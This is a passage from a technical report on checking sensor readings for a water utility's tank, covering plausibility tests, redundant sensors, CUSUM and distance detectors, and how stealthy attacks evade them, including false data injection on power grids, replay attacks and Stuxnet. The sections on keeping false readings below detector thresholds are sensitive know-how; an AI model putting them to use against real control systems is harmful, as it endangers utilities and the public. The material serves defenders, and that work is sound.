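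PCA also raises fewer false alarms than the neighbour methods. The averages published by Ozbek and colleagues imply that, after training on clean data, LOF flagged about 1.5% of normal readings and PCA about 0.14%. At one reading a minute, that is 21 false alarms a day against two. However, PCA missed more of the attack readings, 31% compared with 14% for LOF.

PCA or SVM is the sensible start for the tank, together with the balance equation, whose coefficients come from the drawings and so are unaffected by bad data. The utility can add a more sensitive detector once it has a year of records it can vouch for. PCA trained in 1.5 seconds in these tests, so keeping it running alongside the new detector takes little computation. NSA recommends combining different models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. The utility can also run both detectors on the training record and have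 an operator inspect the hours on which they disagree.

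## Checking live readings against the baseline

A live check compares a new reading with the baseline before the operational model uses it. Several checks are necessary because each misses some faults. The checks that need the least computation run first, mainly because they give a clearer diagnosis, but also to save computing time. For example, if a flow reading in the wrong unit reaches the water balance check, it will trigger a leak alarm, and someone will be sent to look for a leak that doesn't exist.

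The US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS, 2021) describes eleven such tests for live water-level data, in roughly the order of the table below. Each test flags a reading as pass, suspect, fail, missing or not evaluated. The manual's full name for the suspect flag is "suspect or of high interest", which suits a true but alarming reading such as the outflow from a burst main. IOOS advises against changing a flag later and puts corrections into a second set of flags, so an investigator can see what the checks had found when the model used the reading.

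| Check | Rule at the tank | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, unit, timestamp | Complete message, in metres, at most 5 minutes old | Garbled messages, late data, some unit changes | A wrong number in a sound message |
| Range | 0 to 5.00 metres; suspect outside 1.00 to 4.70 | Cut cable, halves of a number in the wrong order | False values inside the range |
| Rate of change | At most 3 centimetres a minute | Loose contacts, sudden jumps | Slow drift |
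| Frozen or missing values | Some change over five readings while water flows in or out | Dead gauge, stalled connection | A stuck gauge that still jitters |
| Redundant sensors | Two gauges agree within 5 centimetres | A wrong zero point in one gauge | Errors that the gauges share |
| Process model | Level change matches net inflow | Frozen gauge, leaks, faulty flow meters | Constant offsets, errors that balance |
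| Distance from training data | The inputs together resemble those the model learned from | Unfamiliar combinations | False but familiar combinations |

### Format, time and range

The software first counts the characters in the message, recalculates its checksum and compares the unit with the expected one. Protocols such as HART and OPC UA can send the unit with the value. Modbus sends the number without a unit, so the software has to detect a change of unit, such as a switch to litres per second, in a later check.

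The tank's level reading needs two timestamp limits. It may be at most five minutes old, and its timestamp may not be later than the current time. IOOS warns that a test for late data does not catch every timing error. If the controller's clock runs ten minutes fast, a reading that is twelve minutes old looks two minutes old and passes the first limit. The second limit catches the fault because new readings from that controller are stamped ten minutes ahead of the current time.

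IOOS checks each value against increasingly strict ranges. A value outside the range the sensor can output fails, while one outside the operator's own limits is only marked suspect. A value outside the usual range for the season is also only marked suspect, because extreme water levels can occur at any time of year.

The widest range, the sensor's full range, cannot catch a level above the sensor's maximum, because the readings never exceed that maximum. In October 2015 a high tide at Wachapreague, Virginia, rose above the highest level that the local gauge could measure, and the readings levelled off near that limit. A tighter limit, a check for flat readings or a comparison with the tide forecast can detect this problem. The tank's gauge can measure up to 5.00 metres, exactly where the overflow begins, so the limit at 4.70 metres is the useful one.

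### Jumps and frozen values

A spike is a single wrong value between two good ones. IOOS compares the last reading but one, y(k−1), with the average of its two neighbours:

spike = | y(k−1) − (y(k−2) + y(k)) ÷ 2 |

The manual's example limits are 0.1 metres for a suspect flag and 0.2 metres for a fail. The formula uses the following reading, so each result comes one reading late. At the tank, the delay is one minute if the check runs on raw values and 15 minutes if it runs on 15-minute averages. Averaging also flattens the spike before the check runs.

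The spike test misses longer errors, but a limit on the rate of change catches their start. Operators of coastal gauges set this limit at 2 to 50 centimetres between readings six minutes apart, depending on the station. The tank's flows determine its limit. With the pump off, the peak evening outflow of 150 cubic metres an hour lowers the level by 2.5 centimetres a minute, so a limit of 3 centimetres a minute leaves a little room for noise.

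A jump from 3.20 to 2.80 metres exceeds that limit, but the test doesn't show which value is wrong, and IOOS allows only a suspect flag. If the next reading is also 2.80, the change is zero and the reading passes, so the software has to keep the alarm on until somebody finds the cause.

For frozen values, IOOS suggests flagging readings as suspect after three in a row are equal to within one millimetre, and as failed after five. It makes an exception for lakes whose level stands still. The tank needs a similar exception for times when the pump matches the demand, because the level then stays constant even if the gauge is working. With the pump off, even the lowest night-time demand of 20 cubic metres an hour lowers the level by 3 millimetres a minute, so five equal readings suggest that the gauge has failed. Readings from a partly blocked gauge may still change a little, so IOOS also checks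 that they have varied enough over the past twelve hours.

A frozen level gauge led to the 2005 explosion at an oil depot north of London. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the accident, describes a tank that was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December. At 03:05 the level on the control-room screen stopped rising. It was still below all three of the gauge's alarm levels, so no alarm went off. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it did not work because the installers had left off a padlock that held its test lever in position. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and the vapour exploded about 25 minutes later, injuring more than 40 people.

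A check for frozen values would have had two and a half hours to raise an alarm. The gauge had also stuck 14 times in the preceding three and a half months. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed, a simple form of the tank's balance check. However, the supervisors at Buncefield had no access to the flow rate of the pipeline filling the tank, and did not know when it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

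### Redundant sensors and voting

None of the checks so far catches a level gauge that has always read 0.40 metres low, but comparing it with a second gauge does. IOOS considers comparison with a neighbouring sensor potentially the most useful of its tests. Its example treats differences above 3 centimetres as suspect and those above 5 centimetres as a fail. When two gauges disagree, the comparison doesn't identify which one is wrong.

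With three gauges, the software can take the median. If they read 3.20, 3.22 and 0 metres, the median is 3.20, whereas the average is a misleading 2.14. Float switches use two-out-of-three voting, so the pump stops when at least two of the three report high water. This tolerates one faulty switch, whether it is stuck at "high" or "low". If any one switch could stop the pump, one stuck at "high" would cut off the town's supply, and if all three had to agree, one stuck at "low" would let the tank overflow.

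The arithmetic looks excellent as long as the failures are independent. If each gauge has a 1% chance of being wrong at a given moment, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. Now suppose that one failure in twenty has a cause that affects all the gauges, such as silt on the tank floor. That adds 0.05%, more than all the independent double failures together. Beyond this point a fourth identical gauge would help very little.

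A vote among sensors went wrong on an Airbus A320 in 2008. The A320 has three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and uses them to prevent a stall. According to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, the French investigators' summary of the accident, two of these sensors stopped moving in level flight. Later in the flight, the crew tested the stall protection and lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. Satcom Guru (2019), an engineer's blog, blames the majority rule, under which two wrong sensors outvote a correct one.

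It happened again in 2014, on an A321. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* records that two sensors froze during the climb, in air at −35 °C. Their reading of 4.5 degrees exceeded the protection limit of 4.2, so the flight computer lowered the nose. It then disregarded the third sensor, the only one working, because the other two agreed.

The check for frozen values should therefore run before the vote, so that a stuck sensor is excluded. Stuck sensors are easier to detect at a tank than in level flight, where the angle of attack may hardly change for long periods. The software should also raise an alarm about any outvoted reading, since it may be correct.

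Sensors that work on different principles share fewer causes of failure. IOOS recommends using such sensors for redundancy and servicing them alternately, at different intervals, which also makes a single mistake less likely to affect both. A radar gauge above the tank would not be affected by silt or by moisture in an air tube. It can fail in other ways, and IOOS mentions a bees' nest in the horn of one, but it is unlikely to fail on the same day as the other sensor.

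Redundancy comes from a tradition of guarding against accidents. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* that engineers developed fault detection for equipment failures, not attacks. A vote among three gauges gives no protection against an intruder in the controller that reads them all.

### Comparing a reading with its prediction

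A process model compares different quantities, such as a level and two flows, and so needs no duplicate hardware. It predicts each reading, and the check examines the residual:

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

where y(k) is the reading and ŷ(k) the prediction. The simplest test looks at one residual at a time and raises an alarm if

|r(k)| > τ

where τ is the threshold. Small errors that persist need a test with a memory. The cumulative sum, often called CUSUM, starts at S(0) = 0 and grows with every residual that exceeds an allowance δ:

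S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ), with an alarm when S > τ

The allowance has to be larger than the average residual in normal operation, or noise alone would drive the sum up to the threshold. The max keeps the sum from going negative during a long quiet period, which would delay detection of a later fault. In the version Urbina and colleagues describe, the sum returns to zero after each alarm. The threshold τ has a different value in each test.

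The first tank of the SWaT testbed has the same three instruments as the town's tank. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, present a program called GeCo that learned the following equation from the tank's normal record:

predicted level = last level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

The level is in millimetres, the flows are in cubic metres an hour, and the readings are one second apart. An engineer can check the result against the drawings. A rise of 0.192 millimetres a second for each cubic metre an hour of inflow corresponds to a floor area of 1.45 square metres. The outflow figure gives 1.41 square metres. The two areas should be equal, so the meters probably disagree slightly.

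Suppose that the inflow is 2.5, the outflow is 2.0 and the gauge freezes. These flows and the thresholds below are invented, and the example ignores noise. The level should rise by

0.192 × 2.5 − 0.197 × 2.0 + 0.009 = 0.095 millimetres per reading

but the reported level stays flat, so every residual has a size of 0.095. A single-reading test with a threshold of 0.5 never fires, however long the fault lasts. With δ = 0.05 and τ = 5, the cumulative sum grows by 0.045 per reading. It stands at 4.995 after 111 readings and at 5.04 after 112, which sets off the alarm. By then less than two minutes have passed, and the water has risen by about 11 millimetres.

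The town's tank is larger and its gauge sends one reading a minute, so the settings differ. An allowance of 2 millimetres and a threshold of 30 millimetres would be reasonable for a gauge whose readings jitter by about a millimetre. With 90 cubic metres an hour coming in and 60 going out, the alarm for a frozen gauge comes after 11 minutes. At night, with 120 coming in and 20 going out, it comes after three minutes. The alarm is quickest when the tank is filling fastest, which is when the water takes only 18 minutes to rise from the upper limit to an overflow.

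Because the formula uses absolute values, noise of either sign adds to the sum and can hide a small steady error. If residuals scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, a steady error of 1 millimetre raises their average absolute value by only 0.2 millimetres, but shifts their signed average by the full millimetre. Keeping two sums, one for positive residuals and one for negative ones, is better for finding small leaks.

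Predicting one step at a time also reveals a lasting gauge error only when it first appears. Each prediction starts from the last reported level, so if a technician sets the gauge 0.40 metres too low, the residual is large once and then normal again. The alternative is to start from a level measured with a dipstick and add up the flows from there. The offset then stays visible for as long as it lasts, but errors in the flow meters add up too. If the inflow meter reads 1% high at 90 cubic metres an hour, the calculated level will be 22 centimetres too high after a day. A utility could run both calculations and restart the second at every dipstick reading.

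The choice of model matters as much as the choice of test. If a gauge freezes, a model that forecasts the level from earlier levels alone will predict the same reading again after a few identical ones, and the residual vanishes. Urbina and colleagues found that models did better if they also included the commands to pumps and valves, and that tests that tracked residuals over time did better than tests of a single reading. Where a plant's designers would not cooperate and the commands were unavailable, models that combined several sensors still did better than models of a single signal.

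### How GeCo learns its equations and what it misses

For each recorded variable, GeCo looks for an equation that predicts the next value from the current value and the values of up to three other variables. It has two templates, one that adds the other variables' values with weights and one that multiplies them. For every combination, it fits the coefficients by least squares on the first 80% of the record, and it keeps the equation with the smallest mean squared error. It then uses the whole record to set the alarm. The allowance δ is the average residual plus one standard deviation, and the threshold is the highest cumulative sum in the record multiplied by a safety factor.

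Engineers can add templates for physics that sums and products describe badly. For the HAI dataset, Wolsing and colleagues added a formula for mixing water of two temperatures, and the program found the right flow meter, level gauge and thermometers for it.

The search is exhaustive, so it slows sharply as the number of sensors grows. The 48 values in SWaT required 1.77 million fits and 15 hours on a server with 128 processor threads. WADI, with 122 values, took 47 days. The town's tank, with four inputs, would need 120 fits. Once trained, GeCo checks a set of readings in under two milliseconds.

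The researchers compared GeCo with five other detectors: SIMPLE, which combines four basic heuristics; TABOR, which models the process as a sequence of timed states; Invariant, which derives rules from data; Seq2SeqNN, a neural network that predicts the next measurement; and PASAD, which checks a signal for departures from its past patterns. Besides SWaT, WADI and HAI, they used BATADAL, a dataset of hourly readings from a town's water network. They counted an alarm as false only if it was at least 60 seconds from any attack.

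| Dataset | Attacks | Share flagged by GeCo | Best of the other five | GeCo's F1 | Best other F1 | GeCo's false alarms | False alarms of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 36 | 86% | 86% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 4 | 14 to 182 |
| WADI | 14 | 79% | 64% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 to 8 |
| HAI | 50 | 90% | 88% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 8 | 4 to 51 |
| BATADAL | 14 | 100% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 to 865 |

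GeCo's main advantage is its low number of false alarms. Invariant flagged as many attacks on SWaT and BATADAL, but it raised 182 false alarms on SWaT, compared with GeCo's four, and 865 on BATADAL, where GeCo raised none. GeCo had the most difficulty with WADI, where it flagged most of the attacks at some point but only 32% of the attack readings.

The other detectors also missed most of the attacks that GeCo missed. They caught only five of them across all four datasets, and SIMPLE caught none of those on SWaT. Some of these attacks may leave no visible trace in the data. Another possibility is that all six methods miss the same kinds of attack, since each looks for departures from normal behaviour in the same readings.

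Two features of the comparison favour GeCo. Wolsing and colleagues tested its rivals using their own or other people's reimplementations, some of which did worse than in the original publications. Invariant's developers reported detecting 92% of attacks on SWaT and all of them on WADI, which would beat GeCo on both. The safety factor also differed between datasets, at close to 1.4 for three of them but 8.0 for HAI, and a plant without recorded attacks cannot tune it for detection. Wolsing and colleagues recommend starting at about 1.5. They also tried GeCo with its default settings on a simulated chemical process, where it flagged all five attacks without a false alarm, although the test covered less than seven hours.

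Adding two attacks to the training data lowered GeCo's F1 by only 4 percentage points on average. The largest fall was 9 points, on HAI, where the share of attacks that GeCo flagged fell by 12 points. Contamination still harmed GeCo much less than the neighbour methods that Ozbek and colleagues tested, probably because an equation with four or five coefficients is too simple to memorise an attack.

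### Learned equations, expert rules, controller logic and neural networks

Experts can write rules by hand as an alternative to learned equations. One example from SWaT is "If the inlet valve is open, the inflow meter must show a flow." Wolsing and colleagues collected 63 such rules from earlier publications, then dropped 14 duplicates and another 16 that raised too many false alarms. The remaining 33 flagged 53% of the SWaT attacks, with three false alarms. They missed many attacks because people write rules only about the parts of a plant that they think of. A complete model is even harder to write, and experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board worked for months on one for SWaT without success.

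Controllers contain rules, such as "start the pump when the level falls to 1.50 metres". Software can extract these rules from the controller's program, but the plant often has no access to it. *SRLR* reports that several state-owned operators classify the code as confidential and are not allowed to show it even to the security firms they hire, and that some vendors withhold core logic from the operators themselves.

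*SRLR* reconstructs a controller's rules from a recording of its inputs and outputs. For each operating mode, it searches for a short formula that reproduces the outputs. In one test, the true rule was a smoothing filter that weighted the last three readings by 0.8, 0.16 and 0.032. From data with artificial outliers, the program recovered weights of 0.7985, 0.1628 and 0.0305. Without its safeguards against outliers and needless complexity, it produced a long fraction that operators would not recognise.

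A serious limitation of recovered rules for input verification is that *SRLR* assumes the sensor readings are true and looks for controllers that respond to them wrongly. If a false reading of 1.40 metres makes the controller start the pump, the controller has followed its rule and no alarm goes off. The rules are useful mainly where a command is an input to the operational model, because they show whether the command fits the readings. The method can't handle logic that has dozens of branches or depends on earlier states.

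Neural detectors need the least knowledge of the plant, but their published accuracy varies widely. On SWaT, Seq2SeqNN flagged 75% of the attacks but had an F1 of 0.18 because its alarms covered only 11% of the attack readings. The LSTM-AE network that Ozbek and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 0.88 on the same plant. The two studies prepared the data differently, so differences between the networks explain only part of the gap.

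| Source of the rules | Result on SWaT | Effort | What an operator sees in an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations learned by GeCo | 86% of attacks, F1 0.86 | Hours to weeks of computing, then a review by an engineer | The sensor, its equation, and the predicted and reported values |
| Expert rules | 53% of attacks, F1 0.79 | Engineers write and test every rule | The broken rule, in plain terms |
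| Rules recovered from controllers | No comparable figure | A recording that covers every mode, or access to the code | The command that does not fit the readings |
| Neural detectors | F1 from 0.18 to 0.88 | Large training runs, little engineering | Often a single score for the whole plant |

*SRLR* has no comparable figure because it calculates its scores using whichever threshold gives the best result, and for some scores it counts a whole attack as detected after one alarm.

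Wolsing and colleagues also tested whether people understand GeCo's alarms by showing six engineers three attacks and one false alarm from SWaT. The engineers explained 17 of the 18 attack cases correctly and proposed sensible next steps, such as checking the real water level. Three recognised the false alarm, and two others said they could find no attack. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the group was small and the researchers recruited it from their own contacts.

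An alarm from the tank's level equation doesn't show which of the three instruments is wrong, but a second equation can narrow it down. If the pump's power consumption still matches the measured inflow, the inflow meter is probably fine, and the technician can start with the level gauge or the outflow meter.

The town's tank doesn't need a learned equation because the drawings already provide its balance equation. Learned equations are worth the effort at a plant with dozens of sensors, where nobody has time to write every rule. A neural detector makes sense as an addition, to catch patterns that no equation covers, if the staff have time to investigate alarms that come without an explanation.

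### Distance from the model's training data

A set of inputs can pass every check so far and still be unlike anything the operational model has learned from. The last check measures how far the whole set is from the training data. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current inputs, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. If the inputs were uncorrelated, d² would be the sum of their squared distances from average, with each distance measured in standard deviations. The matrix corrects for inputs that normally rise and fall together.

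Take the tank's outflow and the demand forecast. Suppose that both average 80 cubic metres an hour with a standard deviation of 30, and that their correlation is 0.95. One evening the outflow is 125, and the forecasting firm has just switched to litres a second, so its forecast of 125 arrives as 35. Both numbers are ordinary, one 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other 1.5 below. For two inputs that lie a and b standard deviations from average, with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

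d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

With a = 1.5 and b = −1.5, d² is 90. If the forecast had arrived correctly as 125, both values would be 1.5 and d² would be 2.3. For two inputs that follow a bell curve, only 1% of normal pairs have a d² above 9.2, so the faulty pair stands out clearly even though both values pass a range check.

The cumulative sum above can also combine the residuals of several sensors. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculate z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r lists the residuals and Σ is their covariance. In normal operation, z averages m, the number of sensors, if the process is linear and the noise follows a bell curve. They then add up z over time in the same way, with an allowance b instead of δ, and prove that the sum stays bounded in normal operation if b is greater than m. For the tank's three sensors, b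 should be above 3. Once b is chosen, the threshold sets the false-alarm rate.

The distance works badly when the training data fall into separate groups. If the tank's pump mostly runs at full speed or not at all, the average inflow may be near 60 cubic metres an hour, and a reading of 60 gets a perfect score although the pump hardly ever delivers it. Using a separate average and covariance for each operating mode solves this. The distance is also harder to use with many inputs. With 48 values, as in SWaT, the covariance matrix has 1,176 different entries to estimate, and two sensors that nearly always agree make d² very large as soon as they differ slightly. Leaving one sensor of each such pair out of the distance helps, and the two can be compared in the redundancy check instead.

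The averages must come from the data that trained the operational model, even if the utility has a newer baseline. After the new housing estate, an outflow of 180 cubic metres an hour will be normal under an updated baseline, but the planning model was trained on old data in which outflow never exceeded 150. The reading's large distance from the old averages shows that the model is extrapolating, and an operator should check its pump schedule for that evening before the controller follows it.

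## False readings that still look normal

A plausibility check can reject only readings that differ from the baseline by more than its tolerance. Accidental faults usually exceed the tolerance at some point, but an attacker can choose false readings that stay within it. In the worst case, the attacker knows the baseline, the detector and its thresholds. If the attacker controls only the tank's level gauge, the two flow meters still limit which false levels can go undetected, but this limit disappears if the attacker controls all three instruments.

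### How large an error can stay hidden

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to measure this limit, starting from experiments at the SWaT plant. One stage of the plant doses the water with hydrochloric acid. The controller starts the acid pump when the pH sensor reads above 7.05 and stops it below 6.95. Water below pH 5 would damage membranes, pipes and sensor probes. The detector's model predicted that the pH would fall by 0.1 per time step, beginning 35 steps after the pump started, and rise by 0.1 per step, beginning 20 steps after it stopped. The researchers applied a single-reading test and a cumulative sum to the residuals, each with a 1% probability of a false alarm.

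Both tests raised an alarm when falsely high pH readings sent to the controller kept the pump running. Only the cumulative sum test raised one when the pump was manipulated to ignore its stop command and report that it had stopped. The cumulative sum test also caught several random manipulations, so its detection rate would have been 100%. But an opponent who knew the detector would not have chosen any of these manipulations.

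Urbina and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the model, the test and the threshold, adapts whenever the defender changes the threshold, and never sets off an alarm. Every detector then has a detection rate of zero, so the rate is no use for comparing them. The researchers instead measure the expected time between false alarms and the greatest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause. Lowering the threshold reduces this deviation but makes false alarms more frequent. The better detector permits a smaller deviation for the same time between false alarms.

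By this measure the pH stage was much less safe than the first experiments suggested. With a linear model, an undetected attack could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, the attack took more than five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely.

The researchers also tested a tank whose controller closes the inlet at 0.8 metres and which overflows at 1.1 metres. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, the reported level rose more slowly than the water. With the single-reading test, a lot of water could spill unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. With the cumulative sum, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented a spill. That is about eight false alarms a day for one tank, which is too many for a small utility. The estimate is rough because it comes from only eight hours of normal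 operation, during which such a detector would raise about three false alarms.

The advantage of the cumulative sum comes from what each test tolerates. If the baseline predicts each level from the last reported one, the largest hidden error after n readings is

single-reading test: n × τ

cumulative sum: τ + n × δ

The threshold τ of a single-reading test has to exceed almost all the residuals that noise produces, while the allowance δ of a cumulative sum only has to exceed their average.

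The overflow pipe in the town's tank is 30 centimetres above the tank's upper limit of 4.70 metres. Suppose the tank sends one reading a minute and its residuals follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre.

| Test at the tank | Largest hidden error after an hour | Time until it reaches 30 centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings, threshold 4.3 mm | 26 cm | 1 hour 10 minutes |
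| Cumulative sum of absolute residuals, allowance 2 mm, threshold 30 mm | 15 cm | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Separate sums for positive and negative residuals, allowance 0.5 mm, threshold 10 mm | 4 cm | 9 hours 40 minutes |

The settings in the top and bottom rows both give about one false alarm every six or seven weeks, so the improvement doesn't come from accepting more false alarms. But the small allowance requires accurate flow meters. An inflow meter that reads 1% high at 90 cubic metres an hour uses up 0.15 mm of the 0.5 mm allowance.

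None of these tests stops the error from growing, and if the utility updates its baseline with the false readings, the baseline shifts too. Only a comparison with an independently measured level stops the growth, so the last column also shows how long the utility can safely go between such comparisons.

At a large US water facility, Urbina and colleagues measured an advantage for models that combine several sensors, but this advantage depends on the attacker controlling only one of the signals. In their simulations of grid frequency, false commands to equipment were harder to hide than false readings, because consumers also affect the frequency and an attacker cannot predict their demand exactly. A controller that corrects accumulated errors brought the frequency back to 60 hertz after false commands, but gave no lasting protection against false readings.

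### What later work has changed

Most of the research that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used single-reading tests, and adoption of their advice has been slow. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) still describes the use of cumulative sums in water distribution networks as relatively limited.

Newer studies also show that a cumulative sum is not enough alone. In *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection*, Gualandi, Maggio and Papadopoulos calculated the most damaging sensor attacks that a cumulative-sum test would miss on a simulated mass on a spring. Longer attacks did more damage, up to the longest they tried, which lasted 550 readings (27.5 seconds). The worst attack produced some large individual residuals, so a single-reading test with a suitable threshold would have caught it after 2.3 seconds. The simulation had no measurement noise,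 so these figures don't carry over to a real plant. Running both tests is still sensible, since the second adds very little computation.

The evidence is mixed on whether a different kind of detector would do better. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) considers attackers who disturb the process and remove the expected effect from the readings. The cumulative sum often missed this, while PASAD, one of the detectors compared with GeCo earlier, did consistently better. In *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026), a large sudden change set off an alarm in all ten trials, and both detectors missed small ones. At an intermediate size, the cumulative sum raised an alarm in half of the trials and PASAD in none. Attackers need a model of the plant to remove the effect of a disturbance, and any error in that model shows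 up in the residuals unless noise hides it.

Defenders can also examine the pattern of the residuals. An error that grows by exactly the allowance at every reading produces identical residuals, whereas real noise makes them vary. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes a detector that compares the distribution of recent residuals with the normal one. To get past it, an attacker also has to imitate the noise, which limits the steady error they can add.

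An attacker who wants to keep a cumulative sum just below its threshold needs to know the threshold, the allowance and the sum's latest value, according to *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025). A utility should keep these values on a different machine from the readings, but it shouldn't count on them staying secret.

*Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) describes software that uses the limit on hidden damage to warn staff while the plant is running. The software calculates whether an undetected attack could take the plant from its current state to an unsafe one, and how close that unsafe state is. In the paper's example, false level readings make a chemical reactor overflow after 34 hours without setting off the detector's alarm. A warning doesn't mean that an attack is under way, but it gives staff a reason to collect evidence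 or check the level another way.

The tank needs only a simple version of this. According to the separate sums in the table, a gauge that nobody has compared with a dipstick for five hours could be wrong by 16 centimetres without anyone noticing. The true level could then be 4.76 metres when the gauge reads 4.60, so it would be prudent to stop the pump until someone has checked.

### Errors that fit the equations of a power grid

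A power grid has far more cross-checks than a tank, but some errors satisfy all of them. Control centres use meter readings to estimate the state of the grid. In the simplified model that Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed, the state consists of the voltage angles at the grid's buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The meters measure the power flowing along each line and the power entering or leaving at each bus:

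z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the state and e the measurement errors. The matrix H depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. Because there are more readings than state variables, the readings have to be consistent with one another. The software finds the state x̂ that fits them best and raises an alarm if

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared residuals. A single faulty meter usually contradicts its neighbours and makes this number large.

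Now suppose that an attacker adds a list of false amounts a to the readings. If a = Hc for some list c, the estimated state shifts by c, and

‖(z + a) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂ + (a − Hc)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The residual doesn't change, however large c is, so a lower threshold doesn't help. Similarly, comparing two flow meters on one pipe reveals the error if only one reads 10 cubic metres an hour too high, but not if both do.

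Such an attack requires knowledge of H and access to suitable meters, and Liu and colleagues stress that both are hard to get. They tested the idea on standard model grids. On the largest, which has 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters could introduce an undetectable error in about 60% of trials. At the weakest point of the test grids, an attacker could do so by controlling four meters.

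These results depend on a linear approximation that leaves out reactive power. A grid's full equations are nonlinear, so an error that fits the approximation perfectly may not fit them. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks* describes attacks that pass the detector but are designed without regard to the grid's algebraic constraints, which a control centre can check separately.

The operator can rule out hidden errors by protecting as many meters from alteration as there are state variables, chosen so that their readings alone determine the state. A hidden error must then leave every protected reading unchanged, so the rows of H for those meters must give zero when multiplied by c. This is possible only if c is zero. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a set is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. For the two meters on one pipe, protecting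 either is enough. The 300-bus grid has 299 state variables, so the operator would have to protect 299 of its 1,122 meters.

That is still a lot of meters to protect, so later work looks for cheaper solutions. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) presents a lowest-cost way to protect only the most important state variables. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) gives a fast approximate method for choosing which meters to protect, and another for placing secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly.

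Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, object that much of this research treats some meters as absolutely safe. They assume instead that a meter's safety depends on how much the operator spends on it, and look for the least expensive defence. Protecting only some of the meters can still help. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023) reports that, in simulations, accounting for which sensors were secured raised the probability of detection by up to 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

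### Replayed readings and Stuxnet

An attacker needs a model of the plant to make false readings fit its equations, but not to replay old readings. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares replaying readings to intruders playing back recorded security video. The recorded readings came from real sensors, so they have the right noise and the right relations to one another. They will pass most baseline checks as long as the plant is supposed to be in the same operating mode as when they were recorded.

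The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security firm Symantec, describes an early version that somebody submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. This version waited until the plant was running steadily, which could take about 30 days, and recorded normal input signals. It then replayed them while closing valves on most of the centrifuges in the groups it attacked. Symantec reports that the code also prevented operators from changing the valves during the attack.

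The malware infected controllers in the system meant to protect the centrifuges. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found that it cut the controllers' legitimate program off from the real input and output signals. Anyone checking the control-room screen or the historian would have seen only replayed values, because the malware had already replaced the real ones in the controllers that fed both.

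Outsiders don't know how much damage Stuxnet did. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakage would explain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) considers the malware a possible cause. Later versions, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, already existed by then. McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether the early version succeeded, and Langner points out that the problems at Natanz could have had a completely different cause.

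A search for exact repeats in the stored readings can expose a simple replay, because noise rarely repeats to the last digit over a long stretch. Residual tests are less dependable. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, explains that in some systems the detector's predictions gradually adjust to the replayed data, after which the alarm goes off no more often than in normal operation. In other systems the predictions drift away from the recording, and the detector eventually detects the replay.

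### A secret signal in the controls

One defence against replay is to add a small random signal, often called a physical watermark, to the controller's commands. Only the defender can predict this signal, and the detector looks for its effect in the readings. A recording contains the effect of an old signal, so it doesn't match the current one.

At the tank, the controller could raise or lower the pump's flow by 3 cubic metres an hour, choosing the direction at random every ten minutes. Each period would leave the level 5 millimetres higher or lower than it would have been without the change, which a gauge that jitters by a millimetre can detect. A replayed recording would have a 1 in 2 chance of matching the direction in one period and a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching it in ten in a row. But ten periods take 100 minutes, and the tank can go from its upper limit to an overflow in 18 minutes,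 so this check can't replace overflow protection.

The extra pump movements make control slightly worse. Engineers often measure control performance as a cost J, which averages the squared deviations from the target and the squared control effort. Liu, Mo and Johansson give the increase in this cost as

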